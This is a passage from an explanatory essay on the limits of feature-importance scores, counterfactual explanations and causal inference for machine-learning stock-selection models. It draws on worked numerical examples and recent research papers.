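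The ranking also depends on which output the analyst explains. *Conditional Asset Pricing Transformer* (2026) splits each forecast return into a part that compensates for risk and a part that risk does not explain, called alpha. Features based on market data made up 39 percent of the importance for the risk part, 17 percent for alpha and 30 percent for the total. An investor who pays a manager for alpha but reads the chart for total returns would think market data is nearly twice as important as it is for alpha.

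Retraining causes the most trouble for importance scores because funds do it regularly. When two features carry much the same information, a model can predict about equally well using either. In a model built from successive decision trees, the feature that an early tree happens to use gets much of the credit for the shared information, leaving less for the other. Retraining with a different random seed can reverse their ranking.

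Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking can fully solve this problem. Suppose one trained version of a model relies more on revisions and another relies more on momentum. A ranking that is faithful to both versions has to change from one to the other, so it can't also be stable, which would require the same ranking for both. The only way to avoid the contradiction is to leave the two features tied, which means giving up on ranking every pair.

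Caraker and colleagues trained 20 versions of a tree model on each of 77 public datasets to see how often the importance ranking of correlated features changes. In 52 of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features ranked in the opposite order from usual in more than 10 percent of the versions. This happened in 40 of the 43 datasets with 20 or more features. They also simulated a lender whose applicants had several correlated kinds of income. For 43 percent of the 6,602 rejected applicants, at least one of 25 equally legitimate models would have given a different main reason for the rejection.

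Correlation alone doesn't make feature rankings unstable. In real data from LendingClub, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated groups of features but no unstable rankings, because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more. The 77 datasets were general benchmarks, not stock returns. Stock-picking models are probably worse affected, because when signals are weak, many different models can perform about equally well.

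How much feature rankings change after retraining also depends on the type of model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared 190 pairs of retrained models that predict how companies ship goods. Two neural networks typically shared only two or three of their top five features, while two tree models usually shared four or five. A linear model gave the most consistent ranking of all 47 features.

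If a fund retrains its model every quarter, an allocator who sees momentum overtake revisions in the importance scores may accuse the manager of changing strategy when only the random seed has changed. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores from at least 25 retrained versions. This steadies most rankings, although one pair of nearly identical features in Taiwanese credit-card data still switched places 16 percent of the time. Because the average describes what models of this type tend to learn, a manager who has to explain one purchase still needs the scores from the particular model that made it.

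Another solution is to score correlated features as a group. Revisions and momentum together get 1.2 in both the independent and the conditional version, so there is no need to decide which version is right. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows theoretically that individual scores fail even for very simple functions if a single group of features is correlated, and that group scores can succeed. However, the groups have to be based on the correlations. Vontobel's themes, such as growth and valuation, are easier to discuss with clients, but features from different themes may still be strongly correlated.

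### What a positive score doesn't imply

Feature-importance scores can mislead an investor who infers from a positive score for momentum that more momentum would mean a higher forecast, or from a score of zero that the model ignores a feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither inference is valid.

A feature can get the same importance score in two models that respond differently when it changes. For example, two models might use only momentum, M. One is a straight line, f = M, and the other is a curve, f = 3M − 2M². Both forecast 0 for an average stock, with M = 0, and 1 for a stock with M = 1. Any method whose scores add up to the difference between those forecasts must give momentum a score of 1 in both models. If momentum then rises to 1.1, the straight line's forecast rises to 1.1 but the curve's falls to 0.88.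 An investor who sees only the score can't tell which will happen.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would have had alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues also make two assumptions. The background data must include some values of the feature outside the range the investor is asking about. The type of model must be flexible enough to behave differently near the stock in question than it does further away, which neural networks easily are and linear models aren't.

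Under these assumptions, any score can go with any behaviour near the stock. Imagine someone who uses scores to decide whether a higher value of a feature would raise the forecast. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of answering yes, among all the models for which yes is correct, and let specificity be the lowest probability of answering no, among all the models for which no is correct. Then

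sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and a person who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would get exactly 1.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how SHAP performs on typical models. To test that, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the five spreadsheet-like datasets, but no method did well on images. None of the data came from financial markets, and tree models might give different results.

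Other authors sometimes overstate the theorem. Caraker and colleagues, for example, describe it as proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but Shapley values have both. The theorem also doesn't rule out using SHAP scores to compare a forecast with the average, though it is a mistake to use them to predict what would happen if an input changed.

The simple fix is to change the input and run the model again. One run is enough to show that the curved model's forecast falls to 0.88. Checking a range of changes takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would be enough to test ten features of a reasonably smooth model, with a better than 90 percent chance of detecting a meaningful effect. A computer can do this quickly for most stock-picking models.

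### Faithful scores for a model that has learned noise

A score can describe a model perfectly and still be useless to an investor if the model has fitted noise. Suppose an analyst fits a linear model to five years of monthly returns on one stock, which have a standard deviation of 10 points, and includes a feature unrelated to returns. The feature's coefficient will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10 ÷ √60, or 1.3 points, so its score could easily be as large as the 1.1 for revisions. Using thousands of stocks reduces the error, but by less than their number suggests, because stocks tend to rise and fall together.

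The real signals are faint in comparison. *Interpretable Factor Decomposition for Decision Intelligence in Large-Scale Financial Markets* (2026), a study of Chinese shares, reports that such models typically score 0.53 to 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A list of the ten most important features doesn't show which ones reflect a faint signal and which reflect luck.

Sometimes the scores do reveal the problem. *Modern Portfolio Theory in the Crypto-Wilderness* (2026) trained a model to predict the returns of cryptocurrency accounts and examined it with SHAP. The month of observation shifted the prediction by 11.4 percentage points on average, the portfolio's sensitivity to the overall market by 2.7, and every other feature by less than 1. The model had learned which months were good for cryptocurrency, which doesn't help an investor choose a portfolio for a future month. An investor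 who looked only at the model's accuracy could have missed this. The problem was easy to spot in the scores because a past month obviously can't recur, but a plausible-sounding feature that had predicted returns by luck would have raised no suspicion.

Market changes cause a related problem. *Predicting Market Troughs* (2025) calculated SHAP scores for a model that estimates the probability that the market has reached a low point, first for July 2023 to June 2024 and then for the following year. The rankings were very similar, which the paper takes as evidence that the relationships the model learned are stable and robust to "concept drift", meaning a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

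Steady SHAP scores show that a model's inputs still look much as they did. The scores don't reflect what the market did next, so an investor who takes them as a sign of a healthy model could hold on to a strategy that has already stopped working.

The scores can change a great deal when a firm retrains its model for new conditions. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) cites a study of property investment trusts in which the important features differed between the global financial crisis, the years of low interest rates and the pandemic. A chart that averages the scores over all three periods may not describe any of them.

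The best defence is to bring actual returns into the calculation. The same paper describes a method that uses SHAP to divide a model's errors, rather than its forecasts, among the features and tracks each feature's share over time. If revisions start to add to the error, the firm knows to investigate that feature. Permutation importance on recent data serves a similar purpose. Both methods need a lot of data, because luck accounts for nearly all of the error in any single month.

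### Reading a score as a cause

Even a faithful score from a model that predicts well doesn't show that a feature causes returns. For example, market-wide optimism can raise both share prices and trading volume. Volume may then get a high score, but an investor would be wrong to conclude that heavy trading makes prices rise.

*Causal Pitfalls of Feature Attributions in Financial Machine Learning Models* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested how often scores identify true causes. The author created artificial data for asset pricing, credit risk and fraud detection so that the causes were known. In the asset-pricing data, two "fundamental" features affected returns, and three "spurious" ones were correlated with returns only through common causes such as market sentiment. The author trained neural networks and XGBoost tree models, and focused on the tree models because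 they predicted best.

Success meant ranking the true causes highest, measured as the percentage of true causes among a model's top k features, where k is the number of true causes. For the asset-pricing tree model, the result was 97.9 percent with SHAP and 100 percent with XGBoost's own importance measure. The average SHAP score was four times as large for causes as for spurious features. In the fraud data, this ratio fell to 3.2 because some spurious features were consequences of fraud and so predicted it well.

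These results are remarkably good for a paper about pitfalls, but there are several reasons not to rely on them. The tree model explained 95 percent of the variation in the artificial returns, far more than a model could explain in a real market. The true causes were also among the model's inputs, whereas in practice a cause such as investor sentiment may be missing from the data, and the model has to use whatever is correlated with it. The results also come from a single random seed, so they could be different with another set of artificial data.

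The paper also reports that integrated gradients and two other gradient methods did much worse, scoring 41 percent for asset pricing and 50 percent for the other two tasks. Guessing would score about the same, since two of the five features are causes in asset pricing and two of the four are causes in the other tasks. The three methods' scores were identical to three decimal places. This is probably because the methods need slopes, which tree models lack, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they find causes.

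*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) gives better evidence that people read scores as causes. It reports a field experiment at a European public employment agency from October 2019 to June 2020. An algorithm rated each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, and a counsellor could accept or change the rating. At three of six job centres, counsellors also saw the six features that most influenced the rating, according to SHAP. These counsellors became relatively more confident in the final rating when those features matched what they already believed to be strong causes of unemployment.

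The extra confidence was unjustified, because the scores described the algorithm and added no evidence about why people stay unemployed. With only six centres, other differences between them could have affected the result, although Wan and colleagues consider this very unlikely. A portfolio manager who believes in momentum could easily react the same way to a chart with momentum at the top. One precaution is to write down, before looking at the scores, what result would count against the economic story. Labelling the scores "effect on the model's forecast" instead of "driver of returns" also reduces confusion.

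### Using a model that needs no scores

All of these problems arise because people can't read the model directly. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that important decisions should use models people can read. She reasons that if an after-the-fact explanation matched a model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its reader usually can't tell where.

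Rudin also disputes that simple models have to be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as income or past defaults, many models often predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. This variety also makes feature rankings unstable when a firm retrains its model.

The usual reply is that complex models predict better. Aas and colleagues describe a clear trade-off in many applications, and in stock selection the evidence mostly supports them. In the best-known comparison, *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), Gu, Kelly and Xiu forecast monthly returns on US stocks. Their best neural network explained 0.40 percent of the variation in returns it had not been trained on, while a linear model with three features explained 0.16 percent. Both numbers are tiny, but the difference was worth a lot of money in a backtest. Before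 trading costs, a strategy based on neural networks had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35, more than double that of a leading strategy based on regression.

This doesn't refute Rudin, because a three-feature linear model is not the best possible interpretable model. Gu, Kelly and Xiu attribute the advantage of the complex models to interactions between features, but an interaction can be easy to read, as R×M is in the example model. A fairer test would compare the neural network with a formula that has perhaps ten features and a few carefully chosen interactions. The number of features has to be limited, because when Gu, Kelly and Xiu gave a linear regression all of their hundreds of features, it did worse than forecasting zero for every stock.

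A complex model can also help people find a simple one. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) trained a neural network to predict short-term price changes and the balance of buying and selling from their recent history. The Shapley values for Apple's shares were heavily concentrated on the most recent observation, and their signs made economic sense. Such a pattern is simple enough to write as a formula, which researchers can test against the network on new data.

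An allocator can apply the same idea by asking how much the best readable model the firm tried would have earned over the same period, after costs. If it would have earned almost as much as the opaque model, the allocator has good reason to prefer it. If the firm never tried a readable model, it doesn't know how much more the opaque one earns, if anything.

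## What do counterfactual explanations add, and where do they fall short?

A counterfactual explanation states a small change in a model's inputs that would have changed its decision, such as "with momentum below 0.5, the fund would not have bought this stock". It comes from changing the inputs systematically and rerunning the model each time.

### Searching for the smallest change

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes the best-known version of counterfactual explanations, meant for people whom an automated system has turned down. For example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 might be told that they would have succeeded with £45,000. This explanation doesn't require the applicant to understand the model or the lender to reveal how it works.

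To find one, a computer looks for an altered input x′ that brings the output to a chosen target y′ while staying as close as possible to the real input x. It minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and d measures the size of the change. The computer repeats the search with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to the target.

In the example model, f = R + R×M, and the stock with R = 1 and M = 1 has a forecast of 2. Suppose the target is 1.5, the threshold below which the stock would not be bought, and d is the total change in R and M. With λ = 1, the search stops at a forecast of 1.75, because going further would add more to d than it would take off the penalty for missing the target. With λ = 10 the forecast reaches 1.525, and with λ = 100 it is almost exactly 1.5. At λ = 100, R has fallen to about 0.75 and M has not changed.

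The result depends on how the search measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = the sum, over all features k, of |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much feature k usually varies. Dividing by it makes a dollar amount comparable with a ratio. Adding up absolute changes also tends to confine the change to a few features. If the search added up squared changes instead, it would lower R to about 0.78 and M to about 0.91, which is harder to put into words.

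A badly chosen distance measure can produce nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades, then asked what changes would give one weak student an average predicted grade. Without adjustment for scale, the search raised the student's earlier grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4, although the scale normally stops near 4. After they adjusted for each feature's spread, it suggested a grade-point average of 2.9 and a much better entrance exam score.

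*Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) lists the usual requirements for a counterfactual: the change should reverse the prediction, be small and involve few features. Many researchers add that the new values should be plausible and within the person's power to bring about. In *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, Černý (2025) illustrates plausibility with a user who gave *Pulp Fiction* four stars. It is better to tell this user that *Kill Bill* would not have been recommended if they had given *Pulp Fiction* three stars than if they had given it one, because they are more likely to have given it three.

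### A large score can leave the decision unchanged

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) uses a slightly different definition. It looks for a set of features where the decision changes if all of them are reset to a reference value, such as the average, but not if only some of them are.

In the example model, resetting either momentum or revisions to 0 cancels the purchase, so there are two counterfactual explanations, one for each feature. The purchase needed both features, even though momentum's Shapley value of 0.5, against 1.5 for revisions, makes it look like a minor influence.

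Their main argument is that importance for a prediction is not importance for a decision. In one of their examples, a system has three yes-or-no features and acts if this score is at least 1:

score = A + B + 10×A×C + 10×B×C

If all three features are present, the score is 22 and the Shapley values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. C gets the most credit, yet it can never affect the decision, because it raises the score only when A or B is present, and either of those is enough for the system to act.

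Calculating Shapley values for the decision itself solves only part of the problem. In the example model, this splits the credit equally between R and M. The split is the same for a second model that forecasts R + M, buys at 1 or above, and so also buys the stock with R = 1 and M = 1. But resetting one feature in the second model leaves the forecast at 1, so the model stops buying only if both are reset. A portfolio manager would need to watch for either feature weakening in the first model and for both weakening in the second, but couldn't learn this from the Shapley values, which are the same for both models.

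Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They trained a model on LendingClub loans and simulated a lender that refused applicants with a predicted default risk above 23 percent. SHAP ranked the loan amount as the most important feature in four refusals. One of those refusals had 6 counterfactual explanations and another had 15, but they shared only one, that the loan was too large.

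For the second applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and income to change. Either change alone would have secured the loan. When they made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but SHAP still gave each feature 0.5.

In another case, a charity used one model to predict the chance that a household would donate and another to predict how much, then multiplied the predictions to decide whom to write to. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model that predicted the amount, yet it appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of the decision to write to that household. Investment systems also combine models, for instance one for returns and one for risk, so importance scores calculated separately for each model could mislead in the same way.

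These few selected cases show that the mismatch happens, but not how often. The counterfactuals also depend on the reference values, as SHAP scores do. When the researchers compared the four refused applicants with similar successful ones instead of the average applicant, the loan amount disappeared from the explanations and low income became the main reason.

The method also needs a clear decision to explain. A fund like Rasekhschaffe's compares each forecast with the day's average, so a rise in the average alone can cancel a purchase. A full search for counterfactuals would therefore have to include the other stocks.

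### What an investor can do with the answer

A portfolio manager can use a counterfactual to see what to watch. The example stock is no longer a buy if momentum falls below 0.5 while revisions stay at 1, or if revisions fall below 0.75 while momentum stays at 1. The second margin is only a quarter of a standard deviation, so the manager has reason to recheck the revisions data before placing the order.

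Counterfactual explanations appeal to allocators because they are easy to check. If a manager says the fund would not have bought with average momentum, one rerun with M = 0 shows whether that is true. Checking a SHAP chart also requires the background data and the software's settings.

Savers benefit most when the counterfactual concerns their own answers. A robo-adviser could tell the retiree, "If you had said you needed this money within six weeks, we would have recommended cash." A retiree who had entered the wrong date would spot the mistake at once. Černý notes that a recent EU court judgment also suggests explanations of this form. But a saver could also learn from such an explanation which answer to change to get a riskier portfolio, so a firm should ask why an answer has changed before acting on the new one.

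Market inputs are different because an investor can't change them. *Counterfactual Explanation-Based Cryptocurrency Price Prediction* (2026) describes a method for explaining models that forecast seven days of prices from the previous 30 days, using data on 18 cryptocurrencies. The method searches for the smallest change to the past data that would move the forecast into a range the user chooses, such as one in which a trader avoids a forced sale. The paper describes the results as "actionable insights" for traders, but traders can't change past prices. They can learn how sensitive the forecast is to its inputs. If a tiny change to one day's price reverses the forecast, the trader should probably not bet much on it.

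### Many answers, some of them impossible

Every combination of R and M for which R × (1 + M) is just under 1.5 is a counterfactual for the example purchase. The search described above returns only the closest one, which changes revisions and leaves momentum alone. A reader could easily conclude that momentum didn't matter. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference in the case of race. They say a counterfactual that leaves a person's race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant to the decision, although one that changes it is evidence that race had an effect.

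A model with 200 features has 19,900 possible pairs of features to change, so there may be thousands of correct explanations for one trade. A manager could pick the one that sounds most sensible. The usual remedy, which Wachter and colleagues recommend, is to show several that differ from each other. Fernández-Loría and colleagues let the user assign a penalty to changing each feature, so the search finds the most relevant explanations first. *Sparse Counterfactual Explanation for Financial Predictions* (Reddy, Chen and Hajimirsadeghi) steers the search towards the features that matter most to the model and tests this on credit risk. An allocator should ask for the penalties or weights before the manager knows which trade they will have to explain.

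Some counterfactual explanations describe markets that could not exist. Suppose a model uses a stock's return over the past year and its price relative to its highest price in that year. The stock is at its high, and the counterfactual is "if it had lost 10 percent over the year, the fund would not have bought it". If the other feature stayed the same, the stock would be at its highest price of the year but below its price at the start of the year, which is impossible. Features that are less strictly linked can still move together. For example, a real fall in momentum would often come with weaker revisions to earnings forecasts.

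Plausible counterfactuals are harder to produce for price histories because, according to *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026), an altered history has to preserve trends, continuity and recurring patterns. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) proposes changing the model instead. The method repeatedly generates counterfactuals during training, compares them with real examples of the target class, and adjusts the model so that its later explanations are more plausible. This may work, but the fund would need to check that the changed model still forecasts as well as the original.

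### Answers that hold only nearby, or only until the next retraining

People tend to read more into a counterfactual than it contains. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who learns that a bank would lend to her if she had $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She will probably assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the bank would still lend to her in two years, when she has saved the money and is two years older. Either assumption could be wrong if the bank's model is complicated.

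The example model has this problem too. For a stock with R = −2 and M = −2, the two negative numbers multiply to a positive one and the forecast is −2 + 4 = 2, so the model buys a company whose profit forecasts and share price are both falling sharply. A portfolio manager who saw only the original counterfactual, in which momentum below 0.5 cancels the purchase, would expect the model to reject this stock because its momentum and revisions are both weaker.

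Günther and colleagues propose that each counterfactual should come with the region in which it holds. For the example stock, the card could read, "The fund would not buy if momentum were below 0.5, as long as revisions are between 0 and 1." They prove that a counterfactual is uninformative about the model's behaviour if it has no such region and the same change would not work for similar cases. An explanation that holds only for tiny changes is also of little use. I think this is the most useful of the repairs for investors, because it turns a single point into a rule they can test.

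Even a carefully stated region no longer applies once the firm retrains the model. Suppose the new version is f = R + 0.8×R×M. For a stock with R = 1, the momentum threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If that stock has M = 0.55, its forecast is 1.44 and the fund doesn't buy it, although its momentum is above the old threshold.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures* (Noorani, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, in which several models share a decision and each has its own counterfactual. The method searches for a single change that suits the whole group, with an adjustable level of caution. At the most cautious setting, the change must work for every model, which usually makes it larger.

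The two versions of the example model show the trade-off. Neither version buys a stock with R = 1 and M = 0.3. Raising M to 0.56 lifts the average of the two forecasts to 1.5, but the new version would still reject the stock. Both versions would buy it if M rose to 0.625. A fund could calculate this threshold for each of its last few models and report, for example, that it has ranged from 0.5 to 0.625, though the next model's threshold may fall outside that range.

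The search for a counterfactual can also be unstable, because it starts over for each case. In *ConTex*, Voets, Tercan and Meisen (2026) instead train one function that produces counterfactuals for any input to a forecasting model, so the explanations follow a consistent strategy. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* takes a similar approach, partly to save time.

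### Results for share prices and mergers

*Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Miliou and colleagues, 2023) tested counterfactuals on share prices. The researchers trained four neural networks on the daily prices of 468 S&P 500 companies from 2013 to 2018. Each network used 120 days of prices to forecast the next 60. The researchers then chose a price range for each of the 60 days and adjusted the past prices step by step, stopping when the forecasts fell inside those ranges or after 100 steps.

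Depending on the network, between 56 and 93 percent of the forecast days ended up in the chosen range. Two simpler methods, which scaled the past prices or used a similar history from the training data, never exceeded 34 percent. But the search was slow. With the slowest network, 50 explanations on a smaller banking dataset took 987 seconds. At that rate, a fund that follows 2,500 stocks would need almost 14 hours to produce one explanation for each.

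The networks forecast badly. Wang and colleagues divided each network's average error by the typical day-to-day price change, and the results ranged from 8.6 to 14.5. They note that a score below 1 means a network beat a naive forecast, but that threshold is too strict for a 60-day forecast, because errors grow with time. If prices moved at random, repeating the last known price would score about 5.2. All four networks probably did worse than that. The network whose counterfactuals succeeded most often, 93 percent of the time, scored 9.4, so an investor could have received a technically excellent explanation of a forecast too inaccurate to be useful.

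Models that forecast mergers have performed better. In *Generating Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Transformers in Financial Text Classification*, Yang, Kenny and colleagues (2020) trained language models to predict from news reports whether a rumoured deal would go through. The best model was right on 89.4 percent of 500 test cases from 2017 to 2019. Twenty-six doctoral students and academics in economics and finance, who answered questionnaires on samples of the same cases, were right 64 percent of the time.

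The researchers explained a prediction by identifying the most influential words, then replacing, removing or adding words until the prediction changed. One prediction changed when "considering a merger" became "announcing a merger", and another when "is buying" became "is potentially buying". Five finance experts each rated 20 explanations on a five-point scale. They gave the new method 4.35 for plausibility, which mainly meant grammar and clarity, and an earlier method 2.00. For whether the explanation made sense, they gave the new method 4.00 and the earlier one 3.15.

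A grammatical counterfactual can still describe an impossible deal. In another case, the prediction changed when the price of a 10 percent stake in Universal Music Group went from €3 billion to €3 million, which would value the company at €30 million. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025) found a similar weakness in three methods tested on central bank statements. Experts and non-experts both preferred explanations that changed the text as little as possible, but the methods may not have handled the specialised vocabulary well enough to produce plausible statements.

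The accuracy figure also overstates how useful the merger model is for investing. Yang and colleagues removed deals that the companies had confirmed and later cancelled, and those deals cost merger investors the most. And a correct prediction earns money only if the share price doesn't already reflect it.

### What would change the return

None of these methods shows what would make an investment do better or worse. If a journalist had written "announcing" instead of "considering", the model would have changed its prediction, but the two companies would have been no closer to a deal. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a man who trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn. It may be true that he would not trust her if she had a different star sign, but that describes his beliefs and is no evidence about her character.

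The example model can be wrong about returns in two ways. Suppose the true expected excess return depends only on revisions and is 1 percent for any stock with R = 1. If momentum falls from 1 to 0.4, the forecast drops from 2 to 1.4 percent and the fund cancels the purchase, as the counterfactual predicted, even though the stock's true expected return is still 1 percent. Now suppose a lawsuit cuts the expected return to −5 percent before analysts or the share price react. The fund still buys the stock, and no counterfactual could include the lawsuit, because it isn't an input to the model.

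*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reviews the field and concludes that the main algorithms have no basis in causal theory and can present spurious correlations as causes. The criticism is fair when someone reads a counterfactual as a claim about the market. It is too harsh for counterfactuals that only describe the model, because changing an input and watching the output directly tests cause and effect inside a computer program, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out.

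*TRACE* (2026) tests explanations against actual stock movements. Its system predicts whether a stock will rise or fall and gives a chain of evidence for each prediction, ending in a news report. The researchers deleted either the news report or an important link in the chain, then reran the system. Accuracy fell steadily as they deleted evidence from more cases, and faster when they deleted the news. This is better evidence than a reversed prediction because it shows that the cited news contained information about price movements, though the news could still have predicted those movements without causing them.

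Another fix is to ask what is sufficient for a decision as well as what is necessary. In *Learning Marked Temporal Point Process Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) study models that predict the next event in a sequence, such as an earthquake. They found that using counterfactuals alone could select past events that gave worse predictions than the events left out. Their method therefore looks for the smallest group of events that predicts almost as well as the full history and whose removal makes the predictions much worse. In the example model, momentum is necessary for the purchase but not sufficient, because the forecast is 0 without revisions.

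Causally constrained counterfactuals change one input, update the other inputs it affects, and then rerun the model. If a borrower's pay rises, for example, their savings rise too. This requires a structural causal model, a set of equations describing which variables determine which others. The method would rule out many impossible market conditions, but it would still explain only the fund's decision unless the equations also covered the stock's return.

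## Can causal inference show why an investment signal should work?

In the causal graph of a structural causal model, an arrow from A to B means that A appears in the equation for B.

One theory is that investors react slowly to news. When good news about a company comes out, analysts raise their forecasts, and the share price rises a little at first and further over the next few months. The causal graph has separate arrows from the news to revisions, momentum and the future return. It has no arrow from revisions or momentum to the future return, because both are only effects of the news. If this theory is right, the example model's two features can help predict returns even though neither causes them.

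Causal inference distinguishes observing a variable at some value from an intervention, which sets the variable to that value from outside. In the usual notation, E[Y | M = 2] is the average of Y in cases where M happens to be , and E[Y | do(M = 2)] is the average if someone set M to 2. To calculate the effect of an intervention, a researcher replaces the equation for M with M = 2 and leaves every other equation unchanged.

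Anyone with access to a model can easily test what causes its output by changing an input and rerunning it. Nobody can rerun last month's market with different momentum, so claims about what causes returns nearly always depend on assumptions as well as data.

### A signal can predict returns without causing them

Suppose that demand from investors, Z, drives both a stock's recent return, M, and its return next month, Y. Both returns are in percentage points:

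M = Z + noise

Y = Z + noise

Z and the two noise terms are independent, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Z is a confounder, because it affects both of the other variables. An analyst who has no data on Z and fits a regression of Y on M gets a slope of

covariance of M and Y ÷ variance of M = 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5

A stock with M = 2 therefore gets a forecast of 1.0. If the baseline is an average stock, any method whose scores add up to the forecast also gives momentum a score of 1.0. That score accurately describes the model. But if someone pushed M up to 2 by buying the stock, Z would stay the same, and the average return next month would still be 0.

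The forecast is still correct for an investor who observes only that M is 2. Among such stocks, Z averages 1, so next month's return also averages 1. Momentum explains 25 percent of the variation in returns in this example, and a researcher who discarded it because it has no causal effect would lose a profitable signal.

The forecast fails when something other than demand moves M. Suppose a company with Z = 0 joins an index, and funds that track the index have to buy its shares, raising M from 0 to 2. The model forecasts a return of 1.0, but the true average return is 0. If such purchases became common enough to raise the variance of the noise in M from 1 to 3, the correct slope would fall to 0.25, and the old model's forecasts would be twice as large as they should be. A manager who knows the graph can check for this by asking why the price rose.

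Purchases of this kind may move prices a lot. *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* (2023) cites an estimate that investors want only 1 percent fewer shares when the whole stock market rises by 5 percent. Extra demand worth 1 percent of the market would then raise prices by about 5 percent. If investors responded as strongly as traditional theory predicts, with an elasticity of around −20, the same demand would raise prices by only 0.05 percent.

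Researchers call an effect identified if unlimited data and their stated assumptions would determine it. If the analyst has data on Z, a regression on both M and Z gives M its correct slope of zero. Without Z, the data are equally consistent with momentum raising returns by 0.5, and collecting more of the same data wouldn't show which is true.

### A control variable can create a false effect

Adding more variables to a regression can also make it worse. Suppose X and Y are independent, again with a variance of 1, and a third variable is a consequence of both:

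C = X + Y + noise

C is a collider, because arrows from X and Y meet at it. A regression of Y on X alone correctly gives a slope of zero. If the analyst also controls for C, the slope on X becomes −0.5. Among cases with the same C, a high X means Y was probably low, since the two must add up to roughly the same total. The regression also appears to improve, because it now explains half of the variation in Y instead of none.

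Controlling for a collider can reverse the sign of a real effect. If X raises Y by 0.2 per unit, controlling for C changes the slope to −0.4. An investor who traded on that slope would sell stocks worth buying.

This danger is greater when explaining past returns than when forecasting future ones. C is partly a result of Y, so nobody can know it before Y happens. A model that uses only data available on the day of the trade can't include a consequence of the return it is forecasting, unless the data is misdated.

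### The case for causal factor investing

Factor investing means buying stocks that share a characteristic, called a factor, such as strong momentum or a low price relative to the company's book value, because such stocks have earned more in the past. Marcos López de Prado, who heads quantitative research at the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, is the best-known critic of how researchers find these factors. His *Causal Factor Investing* (2022) argued that without a causal theory their findings are probably false, because researchers overfit backtests and choose control variables badly.

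Part of the evidence is that factor investing has done poorly. Mathematical Investor's *Can factor investing become scientific?* reproduces one of López de Prado's examples, an index that combines several factors and rose by only about 18 percent between 2007 and 2022. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.29, which over 15 years is too low to rule out luck. But the data are also compatible with a true Sharpe ratio of about 0.8, which would be good. If factor investing has done poorly, overfitting or too many investors buying the same stocks could explain it just as well as neglect of causes.

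López de Prado and Zoonekynd (2024) proved in *Why Has Factor Investing Failed?* that choosing the wrong variables can produce steady losses even if every factor's true reward stays constant and researchers estimate its sign correctly. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2025) went further in *Causal Factor Analysis is a Necessary Condition for Investment Efficiency*, claiming that investors need causal factor models to build efficient portfolios, which have the highest expected return for their risk.

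López de Prado and Zoonekynd (2025), in *Causality and Factor Investing*, looked for colliders in real data by applying the PC algorithm to the daily returns of the factors in 85 Barra risk models. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then deletes a link if the two variables become unrelated after it controls for some of the others. It then looks for colliders to work out which way the arrows point. In the collider example, X and Y are unrelated until the algorithm controls for C, so both arrows must point to C.

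The algorithm can't always determine the direction of causation. In the demand example, M and Y become unrelated once it controls for Z, but that would also happen if M caused Z and Z caused Y. Raising M would increase Y in that case, but not in the demand example.

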